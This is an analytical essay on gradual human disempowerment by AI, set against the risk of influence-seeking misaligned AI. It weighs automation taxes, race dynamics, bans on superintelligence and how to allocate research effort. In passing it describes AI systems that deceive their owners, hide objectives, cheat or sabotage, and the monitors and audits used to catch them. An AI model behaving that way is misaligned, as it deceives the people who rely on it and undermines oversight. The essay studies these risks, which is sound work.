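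Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits usually mean giving up something valuable, in this case 49 on every shipment, and the more companies lose, the harder they will try to get around the limits. Limits also work poorly if other countries don't adopt them, since those countries' economies may outgrow the economies of countries that do. Douglas thought red tape against gradual disempowerment was basically doomed in the long term but pretty crucial in the short term.

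If protection is costly and temporary, governments should probably concentrate it on jobs that give people a say in how power is used. Paying 49 extra to keep a coffee buyer preserves her wage, but paying the same to keep a judge or an election official also preserves someone who can refuse to go along with an abuse of power. Judges and election officials also make far fewer decisions than buyers do. At 49 each, a million court rulings would cost 49 million a year, while a billion purchasing tasks would cost 49 billion. The case for keeping people who can refuse an order is strongest in the military, but keeping them may also be hardest there if a rival's army has replaced its own.

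## How could races to automate be restrained?

In a race to automate, each firm or state replaces people because its rivals will. A firm that keeps human purchasing staff can lose customers to one that doesn't, and an army that keeps human soldiers can lose a war. The race to build more capable AI is a separate contest, mostly among a few laboratories and the governments behind them.

The race to build matters to both agendas. A laboratory that fears falling behind has less time to look for deceptive behaviour, and each new model can do more of the work that gives people influence. The race to automate mainly concerns the drift agenda, and it could continue even if every laboratory stopped training new models. The coffee importer's rivals could still replace their buyers with agents already on sale.

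### Why both firms automate

Suppose the importer has one rival, and while both keep their staff, each firm earns 10 a year and pays its staff 12. An AI agent would do the same work for 2, so automating saves a firm 10. But the staff spend all their wages on the two firms' products, so when either firm dismisses its staff, total sales fall by 12, and each firm loses 6.

If only the importer automates, it earns 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 and its rival earns 10 − 6 = 4. If both automate, each earns 10 + 10 − 12 = 8.

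| The importer's profit | Rival keeps its staff | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Importer keeps its staff | 10 | 4 |
| Importer automates, no tax | 14 | 8 |
| Importer automates, tax of 5 | 9 | 3 |

Without a tax, the importer earns 4 more by automating, whatever the rival does. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. The rival faces the same figures, so both automate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept their staff. Promising each other not to automate would not help, because either could still earn 4 more by breaking the promise.

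A tax of more than 4 on automating makes keeping staff the more profitable choice. With a tax of 5, the importer earns 10 by keeping staff and 9 by automating, or 4 and 3. Both firms keep their staff, and the government collects nothing. The tax has to fall on automation itself, because a 50% tax on all profits would halve every figure in the first two rows and automating would still earn more, 7 against 5 or 4 against 2.

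Now suppose the rival is abroad, where the tax doesn't apply, and automates as before. The importer then earns 4 if it keeps its staff and 3 if it automates, so it still keeps them. But without the tax it would have earned 8, and its rival now earns 14. If the importer needs 5 to satisfy its lenders, it closes and the staff lose their jobs anyway. It might instead move abroad, automate there and earn 8.

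The government could charge the rival for the goods it sells in the country. A rival that made all its sales there would pay 5, which is more than the 4 it gains by automating, so the charge would deter it. One that made only 60% of its sales there would pay 3 and would automate anyway.

### Economic models of excessive automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a more general version of this game. Identical firms in one industry each decide, once and at the same time, what share of their tasks to give to AI. AI costs less than people, but each further task is harder to hand over. Dismissed workers recover only part of their income, and owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Everybody can see what will happen to sales. The results are:

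share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would maximise the firms' joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the sales the industry loses per task, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Each firm subtracts only its own share of the lost sales, ℓ/N, so it automates too much.

One of their illustrations uses seven firms. With the wage set at 100, AI costs 30 per task, so s is 70. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost pay, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35, of which each firm bears 5. If k is 100, every firm automates 65% of its tasks, although each would earn more if all stopped at 35%. A tax of 30 per task, equal to the loss that each firm imposes on the other six, would reduce automation to 35%.

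Some proposals for helping displaced workers would not eliminate this excess automation. A basic income doesn't change a firm's choice, because everyone receives it whether or not the firm automates. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms reduce the excess without removing it. Bargaining by AI delegates on behalf of staff has the same limit, because part of the harm falls on rival firms, whose workers still have jobs and so have nothing to negotiate about. More productive AI increases the excess, because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others, and those gains cancel out when all of them try.

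This is a clear argument for a tax, but the tax is designed to protect profits. At the best rate for owners, firms still automate 35% of tasks. The argument also depends on dismissed workers spending less. If the state fully replaced their wages, ℓ and the ideal tax would both fall to zero. The workers would then depend on the state for their income, as most people did in the invented economy, and drift could continue without any economic inefficiency for the tax to correct.

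There is little sign of the trap so far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say it would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and they describe it as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, US profits per unit of output rose sharply and total hours worked rose slightly.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which people and firms rely on AI too much because each ignores how its own reliance makes the whole system more fragile. The ideal tax in this model rises with total reliance, with the dominance of a few AI models, and in calm periods, when dependence builds up unnoticed. The paper also suggests professional exams taken without AI and stress tests for work that depends on it. These measures fit the drift agenda better than a tax designed to protect sales, because they preserve people's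 ability to take the work back.

Other models support a tax only under certain conditions, or not at all. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers and other cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, find that society does best with a subsidy of about 3% of the revenue of firms that adopt AI. They weigh higher productivity against the higher prices that firms with market power can charge, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas focus on the spending lost when workers lose their pay. The choice between a tax and a subsidy therefore depends largely on what happens to dismissed workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that if most of these workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and a subsidy would be right.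 They doubt this will happen, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

### What a government could tax

An ideal automation tax would require officials to know which tasks AI had taken from people. *Position* rates this tax as hard to audit and its own proposed token tax as easy to audit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more hopeful, since a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival firm could never see. They also show that a rough tax would achieve much of the benefit of an ideal one. In the seven-firm example, a tax of 15 instead of the ideal 30 would bring automation down to 50%, halving the excess automation and recovering three quarters of the lost profit.

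Tokens are easier to count, but they measure how much AI a firm uses, and a firm can use a lot of AI without dismissing anybody. Suppose an importer would pay 5 in token tax if it automated its buyers' work, and 3 if its buyers used AI as an assistant. Automating would add only 2 to its tax, so if automating gained it 4 before tax, the importer would still dismiss its buyers.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, find similar trade-offs in every tax they consider. A tax on purchased AI services would encourage large companies to build their own. A tax on data centres' electricity covers training as well as use, but electricity use has little to do with who lost a job. Taxing profits above a threshold is simpler but affects the decision to automate less directly. Firms might also relabel AI software as something else, or lobby for exemptions that leave smaller users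 to pay. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that taxes on AI software have different effects from taxes on capital such as chips and robots, so one cannot simply replace the other.

A government could start by changing the rules that already favour machines. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers of people must pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards, while using AI brings few comparable costs. Faivre and Cen point out that an employer who replaces a person with AI also stops paying payroll tax. Moving that tax onto something else would reduce the gain from replacing people, and would not require defining AI. In the United States, tax changes also have a political advantage, because Congress can pass them with a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need a supermajority.

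Countries that import their AI have a further problem in taxing it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an AI owner based abroad who charges local firms a licence fee. The firms deduct the fee as a business cost, so corporate tax collects almost nothing from it. A levy on AI revenue, or a tax on the fee as it leaves the country, does collect revenue. Such a levy would depend on where the customer is, so the AI company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters, but customers could still avoid it by moving abroad.

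### South Korea's experiment with robots

In 2018, South Korea cut a tax credit for investment in automation by a few percentage points for larger firms and for small firms that belonged to large business groups. This made robots more expensive for them, much as a tax would. In *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, Braun (2026) reports joint work with four colleagues showing that Korean industries reduced their robot installations by 28% relative to the same industries in Japan. This suggests that a modest change in cost can slow automation considerably.

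The quasi-robot tax did much less for employment. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that affected firms employed more people. In the 2026 version, the average effect on employment is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms with enough money did hire, and they invested more productively, which suggests that the credit had been paying for robots they didn't need. Firms short of money invested less. ITIF (2026), a think tank that opposes robot taxes, emphasises the lack of job gains when it discusses the study.

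A government that wanted to protect people's role would therefore have to look at hiring as well as automation. The Korean results also come from factory robots, which are expensive, heavy and easy to count, whereas an importer can lease an AI purchasing agent from another country in an afternoon.

### Limits on autonomy and agreements between rivals

Limits on what AI may do can restrain a race if they remove the advantage of automating more than a rival. Suppose the law made any contract above a certain value invalid unless a named person had approved it. The importer's suppliers would have a reason to check for that approval, since they could not enforce a contract without it. Such a law would be easier to police than a rule about how a firm organises its offices, although the approval might mean little if the person had no time to read the contract.

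Banning AI systems from owning shares in firms would do less. People own both firms in the two-firm game, and they automate because the savings go to them, so the ban would not change any of the profits in the table. It could matter later if firms began to hand AI systems control as well as work.

A government could also let rivals agree on restraint, which competition law often discourages because such agreements can hide price-fixing. Permission alone would achieve little, because in the two-firm game an agreement holds only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 4. The firms would need a contract that sets such a penalty, which would work much like the tax, and an auditor who could inspect both firms.

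This would be harder in larger industries. In the seven-firm example, five firms that agreed to maximise their joint profit would automate 45% of their tasks, while the two outside the agreement would still automate 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that all seven would ever join. Firms cannot easily observe one another's automation, and punishing a member that has already dismissed its staff and rebuilt its systems will not bring the jobs back.

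Agreements between states could deal with the foreign rival. If both countries taxed automation at 5, both firms would keep their staff wherever the firms were based. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend either such coordination or border charges like those in carbon policy. But states also have reasons to cheat, since looser rules attract business, as they did in one version of Critch's production web. Military automation is even harder to restrain, because a state that keeps its human officers may not find out until a war that its rival has replaced them with machines.

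An agreement to restrain the race to build advanced models might be easier to check than one to restrain automation. Training the most advanced models takes large data centres, and few companies can do it. Automation happens in millions of offices, and an inspector measuring it would have to find out who really made each decision.

### Bans and pauses

Some US politicians want to stop parts of the race to build advanced AI. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and would then require federal approval before such systems were released (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

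*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's new department would monitor advanced models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

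Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes wider calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced AI development, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act. This support fits the two-firm game, in which each firm would welcome a rule that bound both, even though neither would hold back alone. Cappelletti nevertheless thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and by early December it had not become law.

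A narrower proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Representative Ro Khanna is planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would outlaw such systems until the federal government has safeguards in place. Offenders could face criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) also describes the ban as temporary. In November, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026).

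A ban on letting AI design its next model would apply to both races, because a laboratory that does this is also replacing its own researchers. The ban could keep people involved in the work that determines how quickly other jobs can be automated.

The effect of the Sanders–Casar bill on drift would depend on its definitions. The first covers AI that can match people across most tasks. Such AI would make people dispensable, so the bill could prevent the later stages of drift. This definition may also cover models already on sale, as Reason's title suggests. But it would exclude an agent that only buys coffee, and might exclude thousands of other specialised agents that together could do everybody's job. The second definition fits influence-seeking AI much better than drift, which doesn't require any system to plan humanity's disempowerment.

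David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit that warns about AI risks, wants to go further than either bill, with an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Krueger (2026) wrote in January that AI was on course to surpass people in every respect within roughly five years, and that human extinction, whether sudden or through gradual disempowerment, could be more likely than not. He argued that other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

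His proposal has the advantage of addressing both kinds of slow failure before anyone knows which is more likely. A single country's ban would leave its rivals free to continue, so he is right that a ban meant to prevent extinction would have to be international. But he doesn't explain in his short essay how states would verify compliance, or what would stop firms from replacing people with the AI they already have. A body strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere could itself become dangerous.

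### The case against restraint

The profits in the two-firm game leave out most of the benefits of automation. Coffee drinkers may pay less, patients may get new treatments sooner, and people may escape dull or dangerous work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up money incomes, understates what people gain when AI produces more per task. A tax high enough to stop a race could therefore do more harm than the race itself.

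Another ITIF article (2026) argues that ageing countries such as South Korea need productivity growth to maintain incomes and public finances because they will have fewer workers. It adds that slower adoption does not save jobs in the long run and can send investment abroad. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) recommends a 10% investment credit for all firms, the opposite of a robot tax, along with more money for education and retraining.

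These objections are strong against a tax that one exporting country adopts alone, but weaker where employers cannot easily move abroad, as with hospitals, courts and local restaurants. In MIT Economics' *Study*, the economist Daron Acemoglu says that firms have often aimed automation at well-paid workers to shed their salaries, with mediocre gains in productivity. Discouraging that kind of automation would sacrifice little output, although a tax collector could hardly tell it apart from the useful kind.

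Enforcement also carries risks. To know which decisions AI makes inside every firm, a government would need extensive powers of inspection, which it might use for other purposes. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as permission to keep automating as long as they pay. This is a serious weakness for the drift agenda, because a payment from an automated ministry would not restore the public's influence over that ministry.

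### Drift without competition

Raymond Douglas has warned against treating gradual disempowerment as mainly a problem of competition, because readers might then think that dealing with competition would fully solve it. He pointed out that society already contains patterns of behaviour that tend to gain influence without any help from machine learning, and that they can keep gaining influence even when nobody is competing. Technology can also make people harm themselves without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do.

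The ministry that replaced its 20,000 officials did so to save money. It had no competitor, since no other body issued building permits. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, a single firm with no rivals would still automate 35% of its tasks because AI is cheaper. People who let a flattering assistant make their decisions may do so simply because they enjoy its company.

Douglas also asked what would remain of the problem if a powerful world government could regulate all competition between firms and countries. Officials inside that government would still build coalitions, flatter their superiors and buy votes. If an official's AI did these things better than a colleague could, the official would have a reason to hand over more of the job to it.

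## How should effort be divided between the two agendas?

How much effort each agenda deserves depends partly on whether work on one helps or harms the other. A government strong enough to end competition between firms and countries, for example, would also have enormous power over its citizens. Douglas wants researchers to examine many more such trade-offs. Accounts of gradual disempowerment usually hold every other AI problem fixed, but drift, misalignment, attempted coups and faster AI research would probably all happen at once.

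### Work that serves both

An AI delegate is useful only if its owner can trust what it tells her. Suppose one of the coffee importer's former buyers has a delegate that watches how the managers of her investment fund vote. If the delegate has learned to please whoever grades it, it might leave out bad news, and she would collect her income without knowing what the managers were doing in her name. She therefore needs the honesty training and probes that researchers developed to catch deceptive systems as much as an AI laboratory does.

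The drift agenda could help auditors in return. The interoperability rule Greenblatt proposes in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* is meant to give firms the deep access to models they need to build loyal delegates. Outside auditors need the same kind of access. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, only the team limited to conversing with the model failed to find its hidden objective.

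Slower races would also leave developers more time for testing. Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that evaluated models for alignment, expects laboratories to face a dilemma. To be confident that a misaligned model cannot sabotage it, a laboratory may have to deploy the model with expensive safeguards or an unacceptable amount of supervision, while its competitors release something similar anyway. Good tests can help by identifying the cheapest safeguards that work. Slowing the race to build advanced AI would ease this dilemma more than a tax on automating office work would, though the tax might weaken the race a little by reducing demand for the laboratories' products.

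Some methods would serve both agendas unchanged. For example, planting errors among the permit agents' recommendations would also show whether the ministry's officials might notice an agent that had begun deceiving them. Douglas gives the more basic example of studying how language models learn to imitate agents from their training text, and how some may come to have goals of their own and understand their situation. He thinks this knowledge would help with many threats, from deception to drift.

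### When success in one makes the other harder

The importer keeps some human buyers partly because its AI purchasing agent might make an expensive mistake or cheat. Better alignment would remove that reason, so the buyers could lose their jobs sooner if the alignment agenda succeeds. However, nobody has measured how much distrust of AI now slows automation.

Safeguards can also restrict what a delegate does for its owner. A monitor that stops AI from plotting against people might also prevent it from helping them organise. One participant in the online debate about delegates imagined a citizen asking a wise, well-behaved AI whether people are losing power. The AI replies that they are, and that only a massive reform of government would help. But monitors loyal to the state prevent it from advising her on anything that might destabilise the government, so it offers her mental health advice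 instead.

The agendas may also conflict over AI research. Davidson's hope that alignment will keep improving depends on millions of AI systems working on it. A ban on AI that builds better AI, such as the one Representative Khanna is planning, might suit the drift agenda but could stop much of that work, depending on how the law defined such AI. Davidson also opposes keeping people in jobs that AI could do better, provided there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Supporters of the drift agenda would often want to keep people in those jobs anyway, so that humans remain able to govern.

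### One national project or many copies

The two agendas conflict most sharply over centralisation. Douglas guessed that merging a country's leading laboratories into a single nationalised one would ease the race and so reduce the risk of misaligned AI. The merger might also make misuse less likely. But it could make a coup easier, leave the rest of society less prepared for advanced AI, and weaken citizens against the state even if no coup took place.

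Drago and Laine are more firmly opposed. They argue that an AI catastrophe can be prevented either by locking down the laboratories or by building technology that makes the world harder to harm. They think a lockdown is the most likely route to the intelligence curse, because one authority would control both technological progress and the means of economic production. On these grounds they criticize Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a secure national project and the campaign group PauseAI's proposal for a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters. They compare such plans to the "dictatorship of the proletariat", which Marxist-Leninists promised would be temporary and which gave Stalin his power.

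Drago and Laine's alternative starts with specific defences. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, public health agencies would monitor wastewater for new pathogens, and AI would help rewrite old, insecure software. They also support research on alignment and on controlling AI that may be misaligned. They want governments to fund this work on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. In 2025 they thought centralisation was politically infeasible but expected an AI disaster to change that, so they see preventing disasters as a way to protect liberty.

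The official response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has been milder than they feared, consisting mostly of a lawsuit and requests for information. The most restrictive bills have not passed, though a deadlier incident might produce a different response. The greater weakness of their plan is that wastewater monitoring and secure software would do little to expose an influence-seeking purchasing agent. They depend on alignment research for that, and it would have to succeed while several laboratories were still racing.

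Publishing a model's weights has nearly the opposite effects, since anybody with enough computing power can then run and retrain the model.

| | Single national project | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Race to build advanced AI | Probably slower at home, though other countries may continue | Probably faster, because rivals can build on published models |
| Influence-seeking AI | Less likely, if the project spends the extra time on testing | Outsiders can study the model, but nobody can recall or monitor every copy |
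| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Less likely | More likely |
| Coup by whoever controls the best AI | Easier | Harder, if the open models are nearly as capable |
| Society's preparation | Weaker by default | Stronger, because more people gain experience |
| Citizens' influence | Weaker against the state | Stronger, for those who can afford to run a good model |

Open weights have already helped the alignment agenda. Apollo Research built its deception probes on an open model from Meta, and two of the models that Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking were open. But if a published model turns out to deceive people, its developer cannot retrain the copies already in use.

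For the drift agenda, open weights would let a citizen avoid depending on a government-approved delegate. They would also let the importer run a purchasing agent on its own computers, which would make automation cheaper and a tax on purchased AI services easier to avoid. Citizens may also lose the benefit when they most need it. Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that governments were unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise a coup or an effective protest, and would keep the most capable models for themselves.

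Greenblatt's interoperability rule, which does not require developers to publish weights, seems better than either extreme for the most capable models, as long as a government does not choose all the firms that get access. A national project could also do less damage if courts, legislators and independent auditors had access to the same models as the executive. Drago and Laine would reasonably ask who could enforce that access against a government with the only advanced AI in the country.

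### Can work on drift wait?

Even if the agendas never conflicted, they would compete for money and researchers. Davidson argues for putting alignment first and postponing most work on drift, mainly because of timing. By the time people notice an AI takeover or a coup, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents would resist any attempt. Drift happens more gradually, so people could study it as it unfolded and respond far more effectively than they could today, with powerful AI to help them. Everybody would also have a strong reason to stop drift if it threatened to disempower them all.

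Some people who worry about drift accept part of this argument. Duvenaud agreed that an AI aligned with one person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem for them. Douglas would like a formal theory, comparable to game theory, of how a civilisation and its members shape one another's values. His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned early general AI to produce it, but he thinks it is worth trying to develop one sooner.

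The opposing case is that people may lose the means of correction before they agree to use them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from automation could use their growing wealth to turn government and public opinion against protecting workers. AI also gives states more influence over culture, which may make it harder for people to organise. Each year of waiting could therefore leave people with less power to correct problems, even if the tools for doing so improve.

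Duvenaud adds that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before world wars. He also thinks a long period of luxury may come before people have to compete with machines for land or energy. If he is right, the incentive Davidson relies on would be weakest while people could still act on it.

The decline may also be harder to see than Davidson assumes, because figures such as the labour share do not isolate AI's effect. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether a society that has already become worse at reasoning could recognise the problem and coordinate a response. A commenter discussing *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the paper, gave an example of drift already interfering with alignment: national rivalry makes some AI developers feel they must hurry, and they may overestimate their control over the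 process.

Another commenter in that discussion argued that if millions of people who can see the problem will be unable to persuade society to act, a tiny group that foresees it and acts early has even less chance. The commenter imagined a group in 1990 that foresaw the spread of fake news and the decline of democracy around 2020. With $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation, it might not have been able to prevent either.

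Davidson's argument is strongest for research that better AI could later do quickly, such as designing an automation tax or modelling how delegates bargain. It is much weaker for collecting data on how things work now. The ministry, for example, cannot find out in 2035 how many permits its officials could have issued without AI in 2026. Waiting is also risky for measures that people must bargain for while strikes still give them leverage, such as a constitutional rule on payments. Everything Davidson would postpone depends on having trustworthy AI later, so his argument is also a reason to spend more on alignment now.

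### What people in the field recommend

Greenblatt is sceptical of both the interventions that writers on drift usually recommend and the priority they give them. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he doubts that huge numbers of people would die, for example from starvation, if people lost their economic value. He favours a few targeted measures that he expects to bring large benefits for the effort involved.

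Duvenaud is far more pessimistic, putting the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%. Yet when a commenter asked him how work should be split between drift and a sudden betrayal by AI, he answered that work on betrayal was still underfunded in absolute terms and that drift was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", meaning it had fewer projects ready to use more money. He didn't give a percentage, and he thought the question might matter less than it seemed, partly because the two fields need somewhat different skills.

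That answer dates from 2025, and researchers have since developed more ways to measure human influence. But the field still has far fewer tested methods than alignment, where a new researcher can start from existing models and benchmarks.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely the drift scenarios are and which interventions would be best. It recommends starting with more research, and expects policy careers to become more important once researchers understand the threat and its possible solutions. It also says drift might not be a priority, because aligned AI may solve the problem, disempowerment may fall short of a catastrophe, or there may be no good solutions.

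By October 2026, some researchers had said in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* that the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now, and one had called it "a civilization-scale problem".

Little public information is available about how much anyone spends on either agenda. The commenter who made the comparison with 1990 guessed that all AI safety work costs about $0.1 billion a year. Few people seem to be working on drift. When Douglas published a list of research questions in 2025, he promised comments to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan. At his last update, he had received seven plans.

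### An illustrative allocation

A simple calculation shows how neglect can matter as much as likelihood. Suppose influence-seeking AI is ten times likelier than drift to cause a catastrophe, in line with Davidson's rough guess, but already receives fifty times the effort. This second figure is invented. Suppose also that returns diminish in proportion to effort, so that once a field has twice as much work, the next unit does half as much good. Then:

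value of the next unit = likelihood × tractability / effort already spent

Tractability is how much a given amount of work reduces the risk. If it is 1 for both problems, the next unit of work is worth 10 × 1 / 50 = 0.2 on influence-seeking and 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 on drift. It therefore does five times as much good on drift, even though drift is the less likely catastrophe.

On these numbers, drift should still get much less money than influence-seeking. Its advantage would disappear at five units of effort, because 1 / 5 equals the 0.2 for influence-seeking. If a funder could divide all 51 units afresh, the best split would be ten to one, with about 46 units for influence-seeking and 5 for drift, which would raise drift from 2% of the total to 9%. If the guess of $0.1 billion a year were right, one unit would be worth about $2 million, and raising drift from one unit to five would cost about $8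 million a year.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumption about drift | Next unit on influence-seeking | Next unit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| As tractable as influence-seeking | 0.2 | 1 |
| One tenth as tractable | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| AI would later do 90% of the same work anyway | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Half as tractable, and AI would later do two thirds of the work | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| AI would later do 90% of the work, but with a 50% chance of being too late | 0.2 | 0.55 |
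| Work on drift also removes a tenth of the risk of power concentration | 0.2 | 2 |

The second row reflects Duvenaud's remark about shovel-readiness. Drift loses its advantage if work on it is less than a fifth as effective as work on influence-seeking systems. Mowshowitz gives a reason it might be. He argues that stopping people from using AI would take far more coordination than stopping companies from developing it, since every firm and country gains by using it. His argument counts against limits on automation, but much less against measuring influence or building delegates.

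The third row represents Davidson's case for waiting. If AI would later do 90% of the work in time for it to matter, only the remaining 10% is a reason to spend now. In the fourth row, the two doubts together reverse the result, though neither would alone.

The fifth row adds the reply from Kulveit and colleagues that later work may come too late. If the chance of that is 50%, work done now is worth its full value half the time and a tenth of it the other half, or 0.55 on average. In this example, a chance of about 11% is enough to make the two agendas equal. The case for waiting therefore depends on considerable confidence that people will still be able to act.

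The last row uses Davidson's guess that power concentration is as likely as a catastrophe from influence-seeking AI. The drift agenda would reduce some of that risk, since it aims to keep governments and owners answerable to others. Leaving out this benefit makes drift work look less valuable than it is. The calculation should also subtract any harm one agenda does to the other, which could be large for a project that centralised power.

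Much effort can't move between the two agendas as freely as it does in the example. An expert on the internal activity of models might achieve little by switching to tax policy, while hiring an economic historian to study drift would take nobody away from alignment. Funders can move money more easily than they can move people, so they may do best to leave existing alignment teams alone and spend part of any new money on drift.

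### Who can do what

AI developers have to do much of the work on influence-seeking, or at least cooperate with it, because they control training and can examine their models' internal activity. For the drift agenda, they can publish data on how customers delegate to AI, let other firms adapt their models, and build tools that leave decisions to people. They have less incentive to do this, since many of their customers want to replace workers. Duvenaud spent two years asking people at the major laboratories, including founders, what a good future would look like in detail once AI can do everything people can. Almost none had thought much about it. The closest thing he found to a plan was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, which Duvenaud said barely mentioned power, the state, or people's role.

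Safety institutes such as AISI have access to unreleased models and experience in designing experiments. They could use both to test people as well as models, for example by having officials handle cases with an AI system for several months and then without it. But few other public bodies can test a frontier model for deception, so if an institute moved many of its staff to research on drift, it would be hard for anyone else to take over the testing they had been doing.

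Economic ministries can address drift by changing the tax rules that favour machines over employees and asking companies how much their AI systems spend without approval. Their economists and statisticians already do similar work, and the ministries can do little to find deceptive models outside their own offices. Assigning these staff to work on drift would therefore take almost nothing away from the alignment agenda.

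Legislatures have to serve both agendas with limited time. A single law could require developers to report a loss of control before anyone is hurt, and require ministries to report which decisions they have handed to AI. Duvenaud expects politicians of every party to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation. Reporting requirements would at least be easier to achieve than a halt to automation.

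Social scientists could do much of the missing research on drift. Douglas complains that many economic models take property rights for granted, and he wants studies of what would happen if those rights weakened. He also suggests studying earlier shifts of power for lessons about AI. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the questions on his list in 10 to 20 hours. One reader of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues preferred work on its underlying assumptions to more "systemic" work, because a failure of those assumptions would be catastrophic in many other situations too.

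80,000 Hours suggests that people with backgrounds in history, economics, sociology, political science and philosophy may be especially useful, alongside machine learning researchers. Its list of places to do relevant research includes Forethought, Rethink Priorities, Coefficient Giving (the largest funder of 80,000 Hours) and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

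Newer projects combine these skills. One would create an index of how much influence people are losing. Another would train language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1950, and test how well they predict later events. If the method works, researchers could use it to compare the likely effects of present-day policies. There would be little reason to trust such forecasts about an automation tax, for example, if a model trained on pre-1950 text failed to predict the main effects of policies adopted in the 1950s.
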